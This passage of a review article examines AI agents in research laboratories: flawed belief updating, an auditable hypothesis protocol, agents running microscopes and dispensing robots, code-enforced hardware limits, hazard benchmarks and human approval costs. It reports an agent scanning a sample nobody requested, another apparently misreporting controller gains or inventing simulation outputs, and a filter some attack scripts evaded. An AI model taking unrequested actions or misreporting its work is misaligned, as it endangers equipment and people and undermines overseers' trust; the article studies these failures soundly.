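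When agents inherited most of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12 percent or less in the ion and spectra tasks but stayed at 40 percent or above when they were training a property-prediction model. The Corral team thinks that wrong reasoning anchors the agent. In the ion task, replaying a failed run also uses up the sample, which may be a second cause. Spectra don't run out, so anchoring is the likelier explanation there. The A-Lab's GPT-5 agent similarly kept citing a conductivity value that people had already corrected. A laboratory that restarts a failed agent should probably give it the raw measurements without its earlier interpretation.

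### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The team's broadest claim is that better scaffolds alone cannot fix these habits. In the abstract, they attribute 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success to the base model and 1.5 percent to the scaffold. In the results, they attribute the 41.4 percent to estimated reasoning ability alone, and in the appendix they give 45.2 percent for knowledge and reasoning ability together. They estimated both abilities from multiple-choice questions, with 20 to 29 reasoning questions per domain. With only three models, these estimates do little more than distinguish one model from another.

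The share of variation attributed to models or scaffolds also depends on how much the tested ones differ. The three models range from one released in 2024 to one of the strongest of late 2025, whereas both scaffolds are minimal, with no planner, separate checker or cooperating agents. A comparison of three similar models in three very different scaffolds could easily have given the opposite result.

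The scaffold's effect is also large for at least one model. GPT-OSS-120B built no surfaces correctly with ReAct but built all of them correctly with direct tool calls. In the simplest synthesis-planning tasks, the same change raised its score from 5 to 78 percent. Badly formatted output, which affected 41 percent of its records, probably explains much of the difference. The statistical analysis estimates one average scaffold effect for all three models, so a change that greatly helps one and slightly hurts another nearly disappears. The data support the more modest conclusion that switching between two simple scaffolds did not make these models reason well.

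ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) offers some independent support. ARIA, a British research funding agency, gave newer agents a simulated alloy problem with 40 ingredients and let some of them write their own code or keep notes on good strategies between runs. Neither addition automatically helped much, and agents that wrote code sometimes spent a long time debugging it.

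### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of Corral with current models. The closest substitute for its ion task is a November 2026 benchmark in *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026). An agent starts with only the appearance of an unknown solid or liquid and requests simulated experiments until it names the substance or runs out of turns. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each attempted all 200 chemicals three times, with accuracies from 24 to 67 percent. Even the best model's answers were wrong or missing a third of the time. Its accuracy was far higher than any Corral recorded on its hardest ion problems, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

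Tests with invented laws of nature, which an agent cannot have memorised, show similarly mixed results. ARIA built five virtual worlds with about five hidden rules each. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA counts the best of three runs and does not penalise false rules, so these Pass@3-style scores overstate the agents' ability. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 64 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 45 percent. The researchers attributed ten of Opus 4.7's failed runs and five of GPT-5.5's to drawing the wrong inference from the right data, which is close to what Corral's graphs were designed to detect.

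The newest models do even better on practical workflows. GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1 percent of the 70 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, tasks that researchers based on their own work. That benchmark scores outcomes, though, and an agent can reach a right outcome through bad reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed once conditions changed. The paper suggests giving the agent a case in which the standard method is known to fail and seeing whether it notices. A materials laboratory could copy this simple test.

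The clearest sign of improvement concerns the arithmetic of changing one's mind. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of a change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements. Models updated their beliefs badly when they answered at once, but recent models came very close to the exact answer when they used their reasoning modes. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a code tool sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run, but with a Python tool it matched the ideal calculation.

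This weakens the idea that language models cannot use evidence. But the test was easier than laboratory work in one important way, because Filbry and colleagues told the model which eight proteins were possible and exactly how likely each measurement was for each of them. An agent in the ion task has to work out what a white precipitate implies. The agent with the list of 20 structures failed because it forgot the list, not because it got the arithmetic wrong.

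Models can also revise their answers too readily. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) finds that they tend to change an answer when part of its support is withdrawn, even if the rest is enough to justify it. A scaffold that simply pushed agents to change their minds more often could fix their failure to revise but lead them to abandon justified answers.

### A protocol for recording beliefs

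*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) responds to the Corral study with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that makes the agent keep records. Its rules are stricter than those of SynAgent, also from the University of Tokyo, whose agent decided for itself which results supported its theory.

1. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction that can be tested and a probability that it is true, and explains the probability.
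2. After a test, it attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence and states a new probability.
3. For calculations and analyses, the probability can change only if the agent certifies that the method was set up properly and that the result is valid. Otherwise the registry stores the result and leaves the probability alone.
4. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve one that it cannot test further, but it has to give a reason.
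5. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if they have evidence attached or have already reached a verdict.

Nobody can delete an entry, so a reader can trace each belief back to the results behind it. In one example, the probability of a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the agent treated that evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A chemist who has never seen the agent's reasoning can judge whether 2.8 is sensible for that test.

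Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about crystals. For each question, the agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to determine which structure a particular machine-learned potential predicts to be most stable for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. It proposed between 10 and 20 hypotheses per question and reached a conclusion on every one. For one family of oxides, it initially gave a textbook electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, then refuted it after testing lowered the probability to 0.14. A refined version of the explanation also failed, falling from 0.58 to 0.18. These two failures redirected the search towards an exception that became part of the final rule.

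Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared an agent following the protocol with one that planned its work but kept no such registry, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This was almost inevitable, since only the other agent had a tool for recording beliefs and instructions to use it. The comparison shows that agents will follow the protocol, but not that they reach better answers by doing so, because the study did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' rules.

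An obvious weakness of the evidence gate is that the agent certifies its own evidence. The A-Lab's faulty reading for sample 180 passed an automatic check, and an agent under this protocol might well have certified it too. The protocol would have helped once people had corrected the error, because the registry would have listed each hypothesis that depended on the reading. Someone would still have had to revise those hypotheses.

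High starting probabilities are a second weakness. No hypothesis that began above 0.7 was ever overturned. The agent may have given such high probabilities only to good ideas, or it may have tested them too leniently, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge. Merged hypotheses began at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported", so new evidence could add little. Since language models are often overconfident, a laboratory might cap the starting probability or require a merged hypothesis to pass a separate test. In these trials, the final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds the agent had not yet examined. However, the predictions concerned the behaviour of one potential, and nobody has compared the rules with real crystals.

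The protocol also depends on the base model, as the Corral team would expect. GPT-5.5 produced about 15 hypotheses per run on the first question, GPT-5.4-mini about seven and GPT-4.1 four. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations but attached no results to any of the hypotheses. This is a clear case of ignored evidence, and readers can see it directly in the registry, without a labelling model.

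Filbry and colleagues suspect that strict scaffolds for updating beliefs are becoming unnecessary as models improve. They still want the agent to keep an explicit list of its current beliefs, partly so that people can inspect it. Takahara and Mizoguchi want to go further and have ordinary code or a separate auditing agent check the evidence before it can change a probability.

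## Agents operating laboratory instruments, and the physical hazards

An agent that ignores evidence wastes computer time in a simulation, but if it controls an instrument, it can break a probe, ruin a batch of samples or hurt someone. Some of the researchers behind Corral had earlier built AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), in which a language model runs an atomic force microscope. They tested it mostly on the real instrument, and one of its agents lowered the microscope's tip and scanned a sample when the user had only asked it to change a setting.

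### An agent at the microscope

An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a fine tip at the end of a flexible strip called a cantilever. Bumps in the sample bend the cantilever, a detector measures the bending, and a feedback controller raises or lowers the tip to keep the force steady. The microscope records these movements as a height map that can show steps a single atom high. The tip is fragile, and a bad approach to the surface can damage both the tip and the sample.

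*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes how AILA's planner passes each request to one of two agents. One looks up sample code in the microscope's documentation, adapts it and runs it on the instrument. The other analyses images and can start an algorithm that tunes the feedback controller. Körner's *The autonomous microscope* reports that the study later appeared in Nature Communications, but the figures here are from the preprint.

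The team's test set, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, 66 of which involve controlling the microscope. One simple task is to withdraw the tip from the sample. A harder one is to take an image 500 nanometres across with given feedback settings, open the saved file and find the highest point. Each model attempted every task three times, and researchers checked the results by hand.

| Base model (all from 2024) | Wrong answers | Most common error |
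|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | Passing the task to the wrong agent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | Faulty code |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | Faulty code |

GPT-4o averaged 65 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33 percent, with half marks for partly correct answers. GPT-4o's published error categories add up to more than its stated total, so its 29 percent figure is approximate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten GPT-4o on written questions about materials, so knowledge of the science was evidently a poor predictor of how well a model could operate the instrument.

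These models are now very old, and nobody appears to have published AFMBench scores for newer ones. Corral's microscope tasks are the closest substitute, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed complete instructions for them. Agents have since begun operating other instruments. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent from Northeastern University that sets up X-ray experiments and adjusts them as they run.

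AILA also completed some realistic jobs. In one, it took about 19 minutes and 45 images to tune the feedback well enough that forward and backward scans of a test grid looked much alike. A genetic algorithm chose the settings, though, and the language model only started the algorithm and reported the result. In the published log of another run, the algorithm returned gains of 177, 8,338 and 0.007 for the three parts of the controller, but the agent's closing message gave them as 209, 6,623 and 0.011. Unless the log mixes up two runs, the agent misreported the gains, and anyone who entered the reported values would have scanned with the wrong settings.

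### Steps nobody asked for

The unrequested scan followed an instruction to GPT-4o to change the cantilever type to "Dyn190Al" in the microscope's software. This setting identifies the cantilever on the instrument, and changing it doesn't require any part of the microscope to move.

1. The agent changed the setting with a short piece of code, which ran correctly.
2. It looked up the command for approaching the sample and sent it, which lowers the tip to the surface.
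3. It looked up the scanning command and started a scan.
4. It reported that it had done all three.

Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent acts from memory instead of following the request. Their prompt suggests a more specific explanation, because it contains a routine for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", then scan. The agent seems to have started at the first step and continued to the end, although nobody had directed it to approach the tip or wanted an image.

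The team reports no damage, but a person who changes this setting may be about to swap the cantilever by hand, or may not have put the right sample in place. In either case, the agent's honest report at the end would have come too late to help.

To protect the microscope, the team removed instructions for laser alignment, factory calibration and other delicate operations from the documentation the agent could search. This makes a damaging command less likely but does not block it, because AILA's code tool runs whatever Python the agent writes, including any command it learned in training. Removing the instructions would not have prevented the unwanted scan either, because the agent needs tip approach for routine work.

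### From a wrong word to a wrong mixture

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into a procedure for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in arrays of vials. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* (2026) explains that without AutoLabs, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the robot's instructions together. The language model writes the steps in a fixed format, and ordinary code translates them into a file for the robot, because the developers found that code did this reliably.

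The agents in *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, both now well out of date. One test asked for vials containing ammonia at 3, 9 and 12 moles per litre, made from a 28 percent solution. The first step below is a documented error. The rest is an illustration, because the paper does not give the resulting concentrations.

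1. The agent called a tool that calculates a solution's concentration from its name, but entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia".
2. Suppose the tool assumed 100 percent. It would overestimate the concentration by a factor of 100/28, or about 3.6.
3. The robot would then dispense 3.6 times too little, and the vials would contain about 0.8, 2.5 and 3.4 moles per litre.
4. The chemist would plot the yields against 3, 9 and 12, and might conclude that even a great deal of ammonia makes little difference.

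If the tool had instead underestimated the concentration, a robot working perfectly would still have put too much ammonia into vials that it then heated overnight at 60°C. In a sealed vial, the extra gas could build up pressure.

In a test on battery electrolytes, agents without a reasoning model treated a 1 percent solution of an additive as the pure additive. This error makes the dose 100 times too small, so a series meant to run from 0 to 1 percent would stop at about 0.01 percent, and the additive would appear to have no effect.

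### What an F1 score leaves out

Panapitiya and colleagues compared each procedure with a correct one written by hand, and they report an F1 score above 0.89 on difficult multi-step syntheses. F1 combines two measures:

precision = matching steps / all steps the agent wrote

recall = matching steps / all steps in the correct procedure

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means the two lists of steps match completely. If the correct procedure has 20 steps and the agent leaves out four but gets the other 16 right, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. The score would be the same whether the four missing steps were additions of water or capping, stirring, heating and cooling. Across the five test experiments, the best average was about 0.87.

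F1 also doesn't measure quantities, so a procedure that adds 100 times the correct amount of a chemical can still score 1. The team measured quantities separately, dividing the typical error by the range of correct amounts. The best version of AutoLabs had an error of about 0.03, which would be 30 microlitres if the correct amounts ranged from 0 to 1,000 microlitres. Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini made the biggest difference, cutting these errors by more than 85 percent in the complex tasks.

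Self-correction also helped. In guided checks, the model improved its list of steps by answering narrow questions about common mistakes, such as whether the units were consistent or the delays long enough. In unguided checks, o3-mini reviewed the whole procedure up to five times, whichever version had written it. This reduced the errors in quantities by 37 percent for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other versions. Some of the gain for GPT-4o probably came from using a better model as the reviewer.

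The remaining errors were mostly omissions, and an expert working with AutoLabs missed some of them. In one synthesis, she did not notice that the stirring commands were missing. In another, she did not notice that the caps and stirring were assigned to the wrong plates. That second synthesis heats methanol and other alcohols to 80°C, so an uncapped vial could lose much of its methanol as flammable vapour. In a study of reaction times, the agent inserted a delay that made the timers useless. If nobody had removed it, the robot would have used up a full set of samples to produce a misleading graph. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system still needs an expert in the loop.

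### Limits enforced by code

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a laboratory can also stop some mistakes from reaching the equipment, whichever model it uses. A team at Duke University and the University of Maryland built a system to do this for trapped-ion experiments, which use electric fields to hold charged atoms in place and lasers to control them. The experiments are in quantum physics rather than materials chemistry, but as with AILA, the agent writes its own control code and a bad command can damage expensive hardware. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system handles scripts submitted by the agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8.

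1. A program scans the script for forbidden commands, such as ones that would give it access to the control computer.
2. A simulator on a separate machine runs the script and lists every operation it would perform, including each voltage, frequency and pulse.
3. The system compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the system issues a single-use authorisation for that exact script. If any operation exceeds a limit, it blocks the script.
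5. If the script uses a device with no listed limits, or the simulator cannot reach a verdict, the system blocks it and refers it to a person.

No language model takes part in this decision, so a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot change it. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a test set, which suggests it rarely blocks ordinary work. Within these limits, the agent built a full set of calibration routines. With advice from an operator, it also cancelled magnetic noise from the power supply, which extended the ion's coherence time (how long it keeps its quantum state) from roughly 0.2 to 1.5 milliseconds.

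The team withheld the most dangerous equipment from the agent. The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen doser, which has a gas valve and a high-voltage line. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap is not connected to the agent.

Wang and colleagues check only whether each command is within its limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. The limits can be wrong or incomplete, for example if several lasers are each within their own limit but too powerful together. The simulator also returns zero for every light measurement, so if a script does one thing after a low reading and another after a high one, the simulator tests only the first. The filter is meant to reject such scripts, but it cannot recognise them all.

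Limits of this kind would stop a furnace from exceeding its maximum temperature or a pump from overfilling a vial. Incompatible chemicals are harder to guard against because each addition can be harmless by itself. To judge whether adding an acid is safe, the software needs a record of whether the vial already contains bleach, since the two together release chlorine gas. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing anything with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), into checks that run during an experiment. A system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) combines a table of incompatible chemicals with limits on volume, stirring speed and the space around moving parts, and applies them in a simulation before the run. Both depend on an accurate record of what each container holds, so they would fail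 if a bottle were mislabelled.

### Recognising a hazard

If no rule covers a hazard, a person or the agent has to notice it. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models notice hazards in 164 tasks set at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Each model saw images from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and had to list the hazards, explain the danger and plan what to do, including refusing the task if it was too dangerous.

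| | Multiple-choice questions | Overall safety score | Dangerous scenes rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the best safety score of the models shown. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at rating dangerous scenes, but it still rated 23 percent of them as safer than they were. Models often overlooked transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores were almost 10 points apart, so a multiple-choice safety test is a poor way to choose between models.

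The overall score may exaggerate the gap between models and people because it penalises a model for naming hazards that the annotators did not list. GPT-5.2 found 70 percent of the listed hazards, but only 42 percent of those it named were on the list. Some of the extra ones may have been real, and a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed danger. The underestimates in dangerous scenes are therefore the more worrying result. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

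A camera system can also monitor the room while the robots work. *Chemist Eye* uses a vision-language model to look for fires and for people without protective equipment, then warns staff and tries to steer mobile robots away. In tests with data from a laboratory with three such robots, it reports 88 percent for spotting possible hazards and 95 percent for deciding what to do. The system is useful as extra protection, but these scores are too low for it to replace a smoke detector or an emergency stop.

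### Accidents on record, and misuse

There is no known report of a language-model agent causing a serious laboratory accident. The documented cases are unwanted actions and faulty procedures, and worse outcomes are still hypothetical.

| Kind of error | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested action | AILA lowers the tip and scans a sample | Happened on a real microscope, with no reported damage |
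| Wrong concentration | AutoLabs enters "ammonia" for a 28 percent solution | Documented in a written procedure |
| Omitted step | AutoLabs leaves out stirring or cooling | Documented in written procedures |
| Wrong unit | A robot dispenses millilitres instead of microlitres and floods a plate | Hypothetical |
| Incompatible reagents | A robot adds acid to a vial of bleach | Hypothetical |
| Setting out of range | A script sends too much power to an ion trap | Hypothetical in normal use, and blocked in tests |

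The lack of accidents is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories let agents control hazardous equipment, and those that do may not publish their near misses. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* argues for putting safety at the centre of the field as automated laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that developers report unsafe episodes, blocked actions and human interventions alongside success rates. A laboratory could use those figures to estimate how often an agent attempts something dangerous before any accident happens.

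Someone could also misuse an agent, for instance to make a harmful substance. Limits designed to prevent accidents only partly prevent this, because a harmful procedure can keep every volume and temperature within its normal range. Wang and colleagues designed their filter for an agent that makes mistakes, and when they deliberately attacked the filter, some scripts got past it. A laboratory therefore also needs to control who can instruct the agent and which chemicals it can obtain, and to keep a log that neither the user nor the agent can alter.

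## Human approval before an experiment runs

Code can stop a pump from overfilling a vial, but it can't judge whether an experiment is worth running. A person can decide that for each run, set limits for a whole campaign, or give the agent better instructions at the start. All of these take an expert's time, and reviewers who approve one request after another miss many problems.

### An agent that measures but cannot operate the instrument

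*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that runs on Claude Opus 5. The agent chooses which samples to measure and interprets the results, but each of its requests must pass software checks before reaching the instrument. The instrument pumps each sample through a packed tube, which different compounds leave at different times. A mass spectrometer then measures the masses of their ions, and a second detector measures how much light the compounds absorb.

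The campaign tested ways of joining two molecules of p-toluidine to make 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene, a dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four amounts each, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. The agent's job was to find the well with the most product.

Before the campaign, the agent drafts its limits and a researcher sees them on an approval card. The card lists the objective, the wells the agent may use, the instrument method and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement of one sample). After approving it, the researcher doesn't have to sign off on individual runs.

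| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choose, measure and interpret a well, repeat a failed one, or end the campaign | The agent, within the approved limits |
| Run a single sample outside a campaign | The agent, but only while a researcher has "Agent execution" switched on |
| Start a campaign | A researcher, from limits the agent has drafted |
| Measure an unregistered sample, exceed the injection limit, delete records or edit the log | Nobody, because the software does not let the agent do it |

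The system logs the conversation, the plan, the status of each well, the raw instrument files, and every tool call with its inputs and result. These records matter because the agent can work unobserved for a long time. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one, the agent tried to run a sample before a researcher had switched on agent execution. After the refusal, it posted its request in the project's chat room and waited. The other 11 were mostly scheduling conflicts, such as queueing a well twice or submitting a sample while another session had control of the instrument. The checks worked, but the campaign hardly tested whether they would stop an agent that kept trying to exceed its authority.

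The campaign also exposed two gaps. The agent had made 11 single injections before anyone approved the campaign, and these did not count towards its limit. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database, outside the approval step. The campaign used 20 injections, so the higher limit made no difference, but anyone able to edit that record could loosen the agent's limits without approval.

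### What the chemists checked

Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The highest-yielding well contained four equivalents of it (four units for each molecule of p-toluidine) and reached about 30 percent of the maximum possible yield. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems contained only 7 to 8 percent as much product. Two of those systems used up nearly all the p-toluidine, so an agent that judged oxidants only by how much starting material disappeared would have chosen badly.

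Three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the product and found it consistent with the data. The team then made a pure sample of the dye by another route and confirmed that it gave the same signals, which is stronger evidence than agreement among reviewers. They also remeasured the peaks with the instrument maker's software, and the same well ranked first.

The best amount of permanganate is less certain than the best oxidant. With 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents, the wells gave 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent of the top well's product. Such a sharp fall and rise is odd and much larger than the measurement uncertainty of about 13 percent. The maker's software shows the same pattern, so the agent probably read the peaks correctly. But the team prepared each condition only once, and something may have gone wrong with one of the wells. A chemist would want to repeat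 the last three conditions before using four times as much permanganate as might be necessary.

### The seventh injection

Because the researcher had asked for every well, the real campaign could not show whether the agent chooses wells efficiently. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the stored data. The agent again selected wells one at a time, and a simulated instrument returned the file recorded earlier for that well.

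| Injection limit | Replays that identified the best well |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. Testing the 28 wells in random order would reach it at position 14.5 on average, or (1 + 28)/2. At 15 minutes per run, the agent's order saves nearly two hours of instrument time, while its reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign. When the limit was 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. That was a single replay, but it suggests that whoever sets the limit also affects how the agent searches.

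Random order is a weak baseline for this plate. A chemist could measure one well of each oxidant at the same amount, then try the other three amounts of the best oxidant. Permanganate is the best oxidant at every amount, so this rule would find the best well within nine injections. If the starting amount and the order of wells were random, the rule would take 6.9 injections on average, about the same as the agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed schedules and Bayesian optimisation could also exploit the plate's layout, but they leave those comparisons for later.

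They also report that every replay with at least 12 injections recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems, but they say elsewhere that the middle three were too close to rank reliably. The simulator returned the same file each time, so the agent could reproduce a ranking that partly reflects measurement error.

### One sentence of advice

An expert can also intervene before the agent has planned anything. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) describe an agent at Rice University that writes its own Python code to run simulations. In April 2026 they reported its work on a single layer of CuInP₂S₆. This material is ferroelectric, meaning it has a built-in electric polarisation that a field can reverse. The polarisation reverses when copper atoms hop across an energy barrier.

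| Task | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a machine-learned potential | The goal only | Force error of 0.082 eV/Å, but no copper atom had crossed the barrier |
| The same | A relevant paper, and an instruction to simulate at least 20 picoseconds per temperature | Force error of 0.098 eV/Å, with many crossings in the data |
| Find the temperature at which the polarisation disappears | The goal only | 230 ± 35 kelvin |
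| The same | An instruction to check first that the simulation had settled | 261 ± 10 kelvin |

In its first attempt at the potential, the agent simulated one picosecond at each temperature. A specialist would know that copper needs roughly ten picoseconds or more to cross. The agent then tested this potential on similarly short simulations, where its error was low because they contained nothing difficult. The better potential had a larger error because its test included the crossings. Both errors met the target of 0.10, so a supervisor who compared only the errors would have picked the worse potential.

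Approving each command would probably not have helped. The agent's code ran, and the agent fixed its own software errors both times. The mistake was in the plan, and correcting it took one sentence.

In the temperature task, the material appeared more strongly polarised at 350 kelvin than at 300 in the first results, a warning sign that the agent overlooked. Once instructed to check, the agent ran a trial simulation, saw the polarisation flip back and forth, and switched to a measure that ignores its direction. It also finished in 8 steps instead of 17.

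Each version ran only once, and the second attempt at the potential added both the paper and the time limit, so their separate effects are unknown. The narrower uncertainty also does not prove that 261 kelvin is right. When Zhang and Yakobson had the agent repeat the calculation for a thick crystal, it obtained 343 kelvin, close to the 340 kelvin that other researchers had found with the same potential, but they had specified the simulation length and what to measure for that run.

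### When review pays for itself

A proposal is workable here if it would meet the laboratory's criterion when run. Let p be the share of proposals that are workable, C the cost of a run and r the cost of reviewing a proposal. The reviewer approves a share s of the workable proposals and a share f of the unworkable ones.

Without review, the laboratory runs 1/p proposals for every workable one:

cost per workable run = C / p

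With review, every proposal costs r. The reviewer approves ps + (1 − p)f of them, each of which then costs C to run, and only ps are both approved and workable:

cost per workable run = [r + C(ps + (1 − p)f)] / (ps)

If 5 percent of proposals are workable and each run costs $500, a laboratory that runs every proposal spends an average of $10,000 for each workable one. Reviewing every proposal first, at $50 each, lowers this to about $3,700 if the reviewer approves 90 percent of the workable proposals and 20 percent of the others. If the reviewer approves 90 percent of both kinds, the average rises to about $11,100, because the laboratory pays for reviews that don't increase the share of workable proposals among those it runs.

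Setting the two costs equal and simplifying gives the condition under which review saves money:

r < C(1 − p)(s − f)

The discerning reviewer in this example is therefore worth up to about $330 per proposal. The difference s − f matters most, because a reviewer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones isn't worth paying for. Review is also worth less when most proposals are good. The same reviewer would be worth only $49 per proposal if 86 percent were workable, which is the share of ElementsClaw's candidates that turned out to superconduct.

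The formula treats a reviewer's answer as yes or no, but chemists often repair a proposal. Chemists working with *ReTRACE* (2026), an agent that plans the synthesis of organic molecules, reviewed and revised its proposed routes to two targets before starting laboratory work. s and f therefore understate the value of a reviewer who can make unworkable proposals workable.

### How well experts judge

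No published study appears to have measured s and f for materials chemists reviewing an agent's experiments. Studies of related judgments suggest that a single expert's opinion is fairly unreliable. In *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (2026), three chemists graded the labels that software had given to 69 reactions. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.40 for the language model's labels. Judging the label of a known reaction should be easier than judging whether a new reaction will work.

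*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared two experts' ratings of how well agents predicted the outcomes of experiments. The correlation between the experts was 0.65 for individual records of an agent's work, and 0.94 after averaging each expert's ratings for each model. Experts are therefore better at choosing which agent to use than at deciding whether to trust a particular proposal.

The specialists Sehwag and colleagues tested could at least tell which experimental results were predictable. A reviewer could use the same skill to separate proposals that theory or experience clearly rules out from those that only an experiment can settle.

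A language model could do a first round of review cheaply. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge proposals for machine-learning research. They passed 91 percent of the proposals that were sound by expert standards, but also 65 percent of the unsound ones. Harsher instructions cut the share of unsound proposals passed to about 15 percent, but the models' overall score rose only modestly, which implies that they also rejected many more sound proposals. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better of two furnace recipes 72 percent of the time, mostly by comparing temperatures.

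### Tired reviewers

The clearest evidence on fatigue comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

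Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17 to 5 percent within the same study.

Ordinary Claude Code users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans and 3 percent of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully or disagree with them more often.

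People who set permission rules in advance may still approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages. People who were asked to decide on every action let through 40 percent of these seven. Others first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They let through more, mainly because 81 percent of their rules were "ask", and when the assistant asked about an out-of-scope action, they approved it 67 percent of the time. One possible reason is that people trust a system more after setting its rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing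 group later, without random assignment, so the difference between the groups may not be due to the rules alone.

These figures can be put into the cost formula, again with 5 percent of proposals workable, $500 runs and $50 reviews.

| Reviewer | Good proposals approved (s) | Bad proposals approved (f) | Cost per workable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | $10,000 |
| Discerning reviewer (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.20 | $3,700 |
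| Yan's participants, approving every action | 0.94 | 0.40 | $5,600 |
| SoundnessBench's language models | 0.91 | 0.65 | $8,400 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 0.97 | 0.86 | $10,000 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 0.97 | 0.95 | $10,800 |

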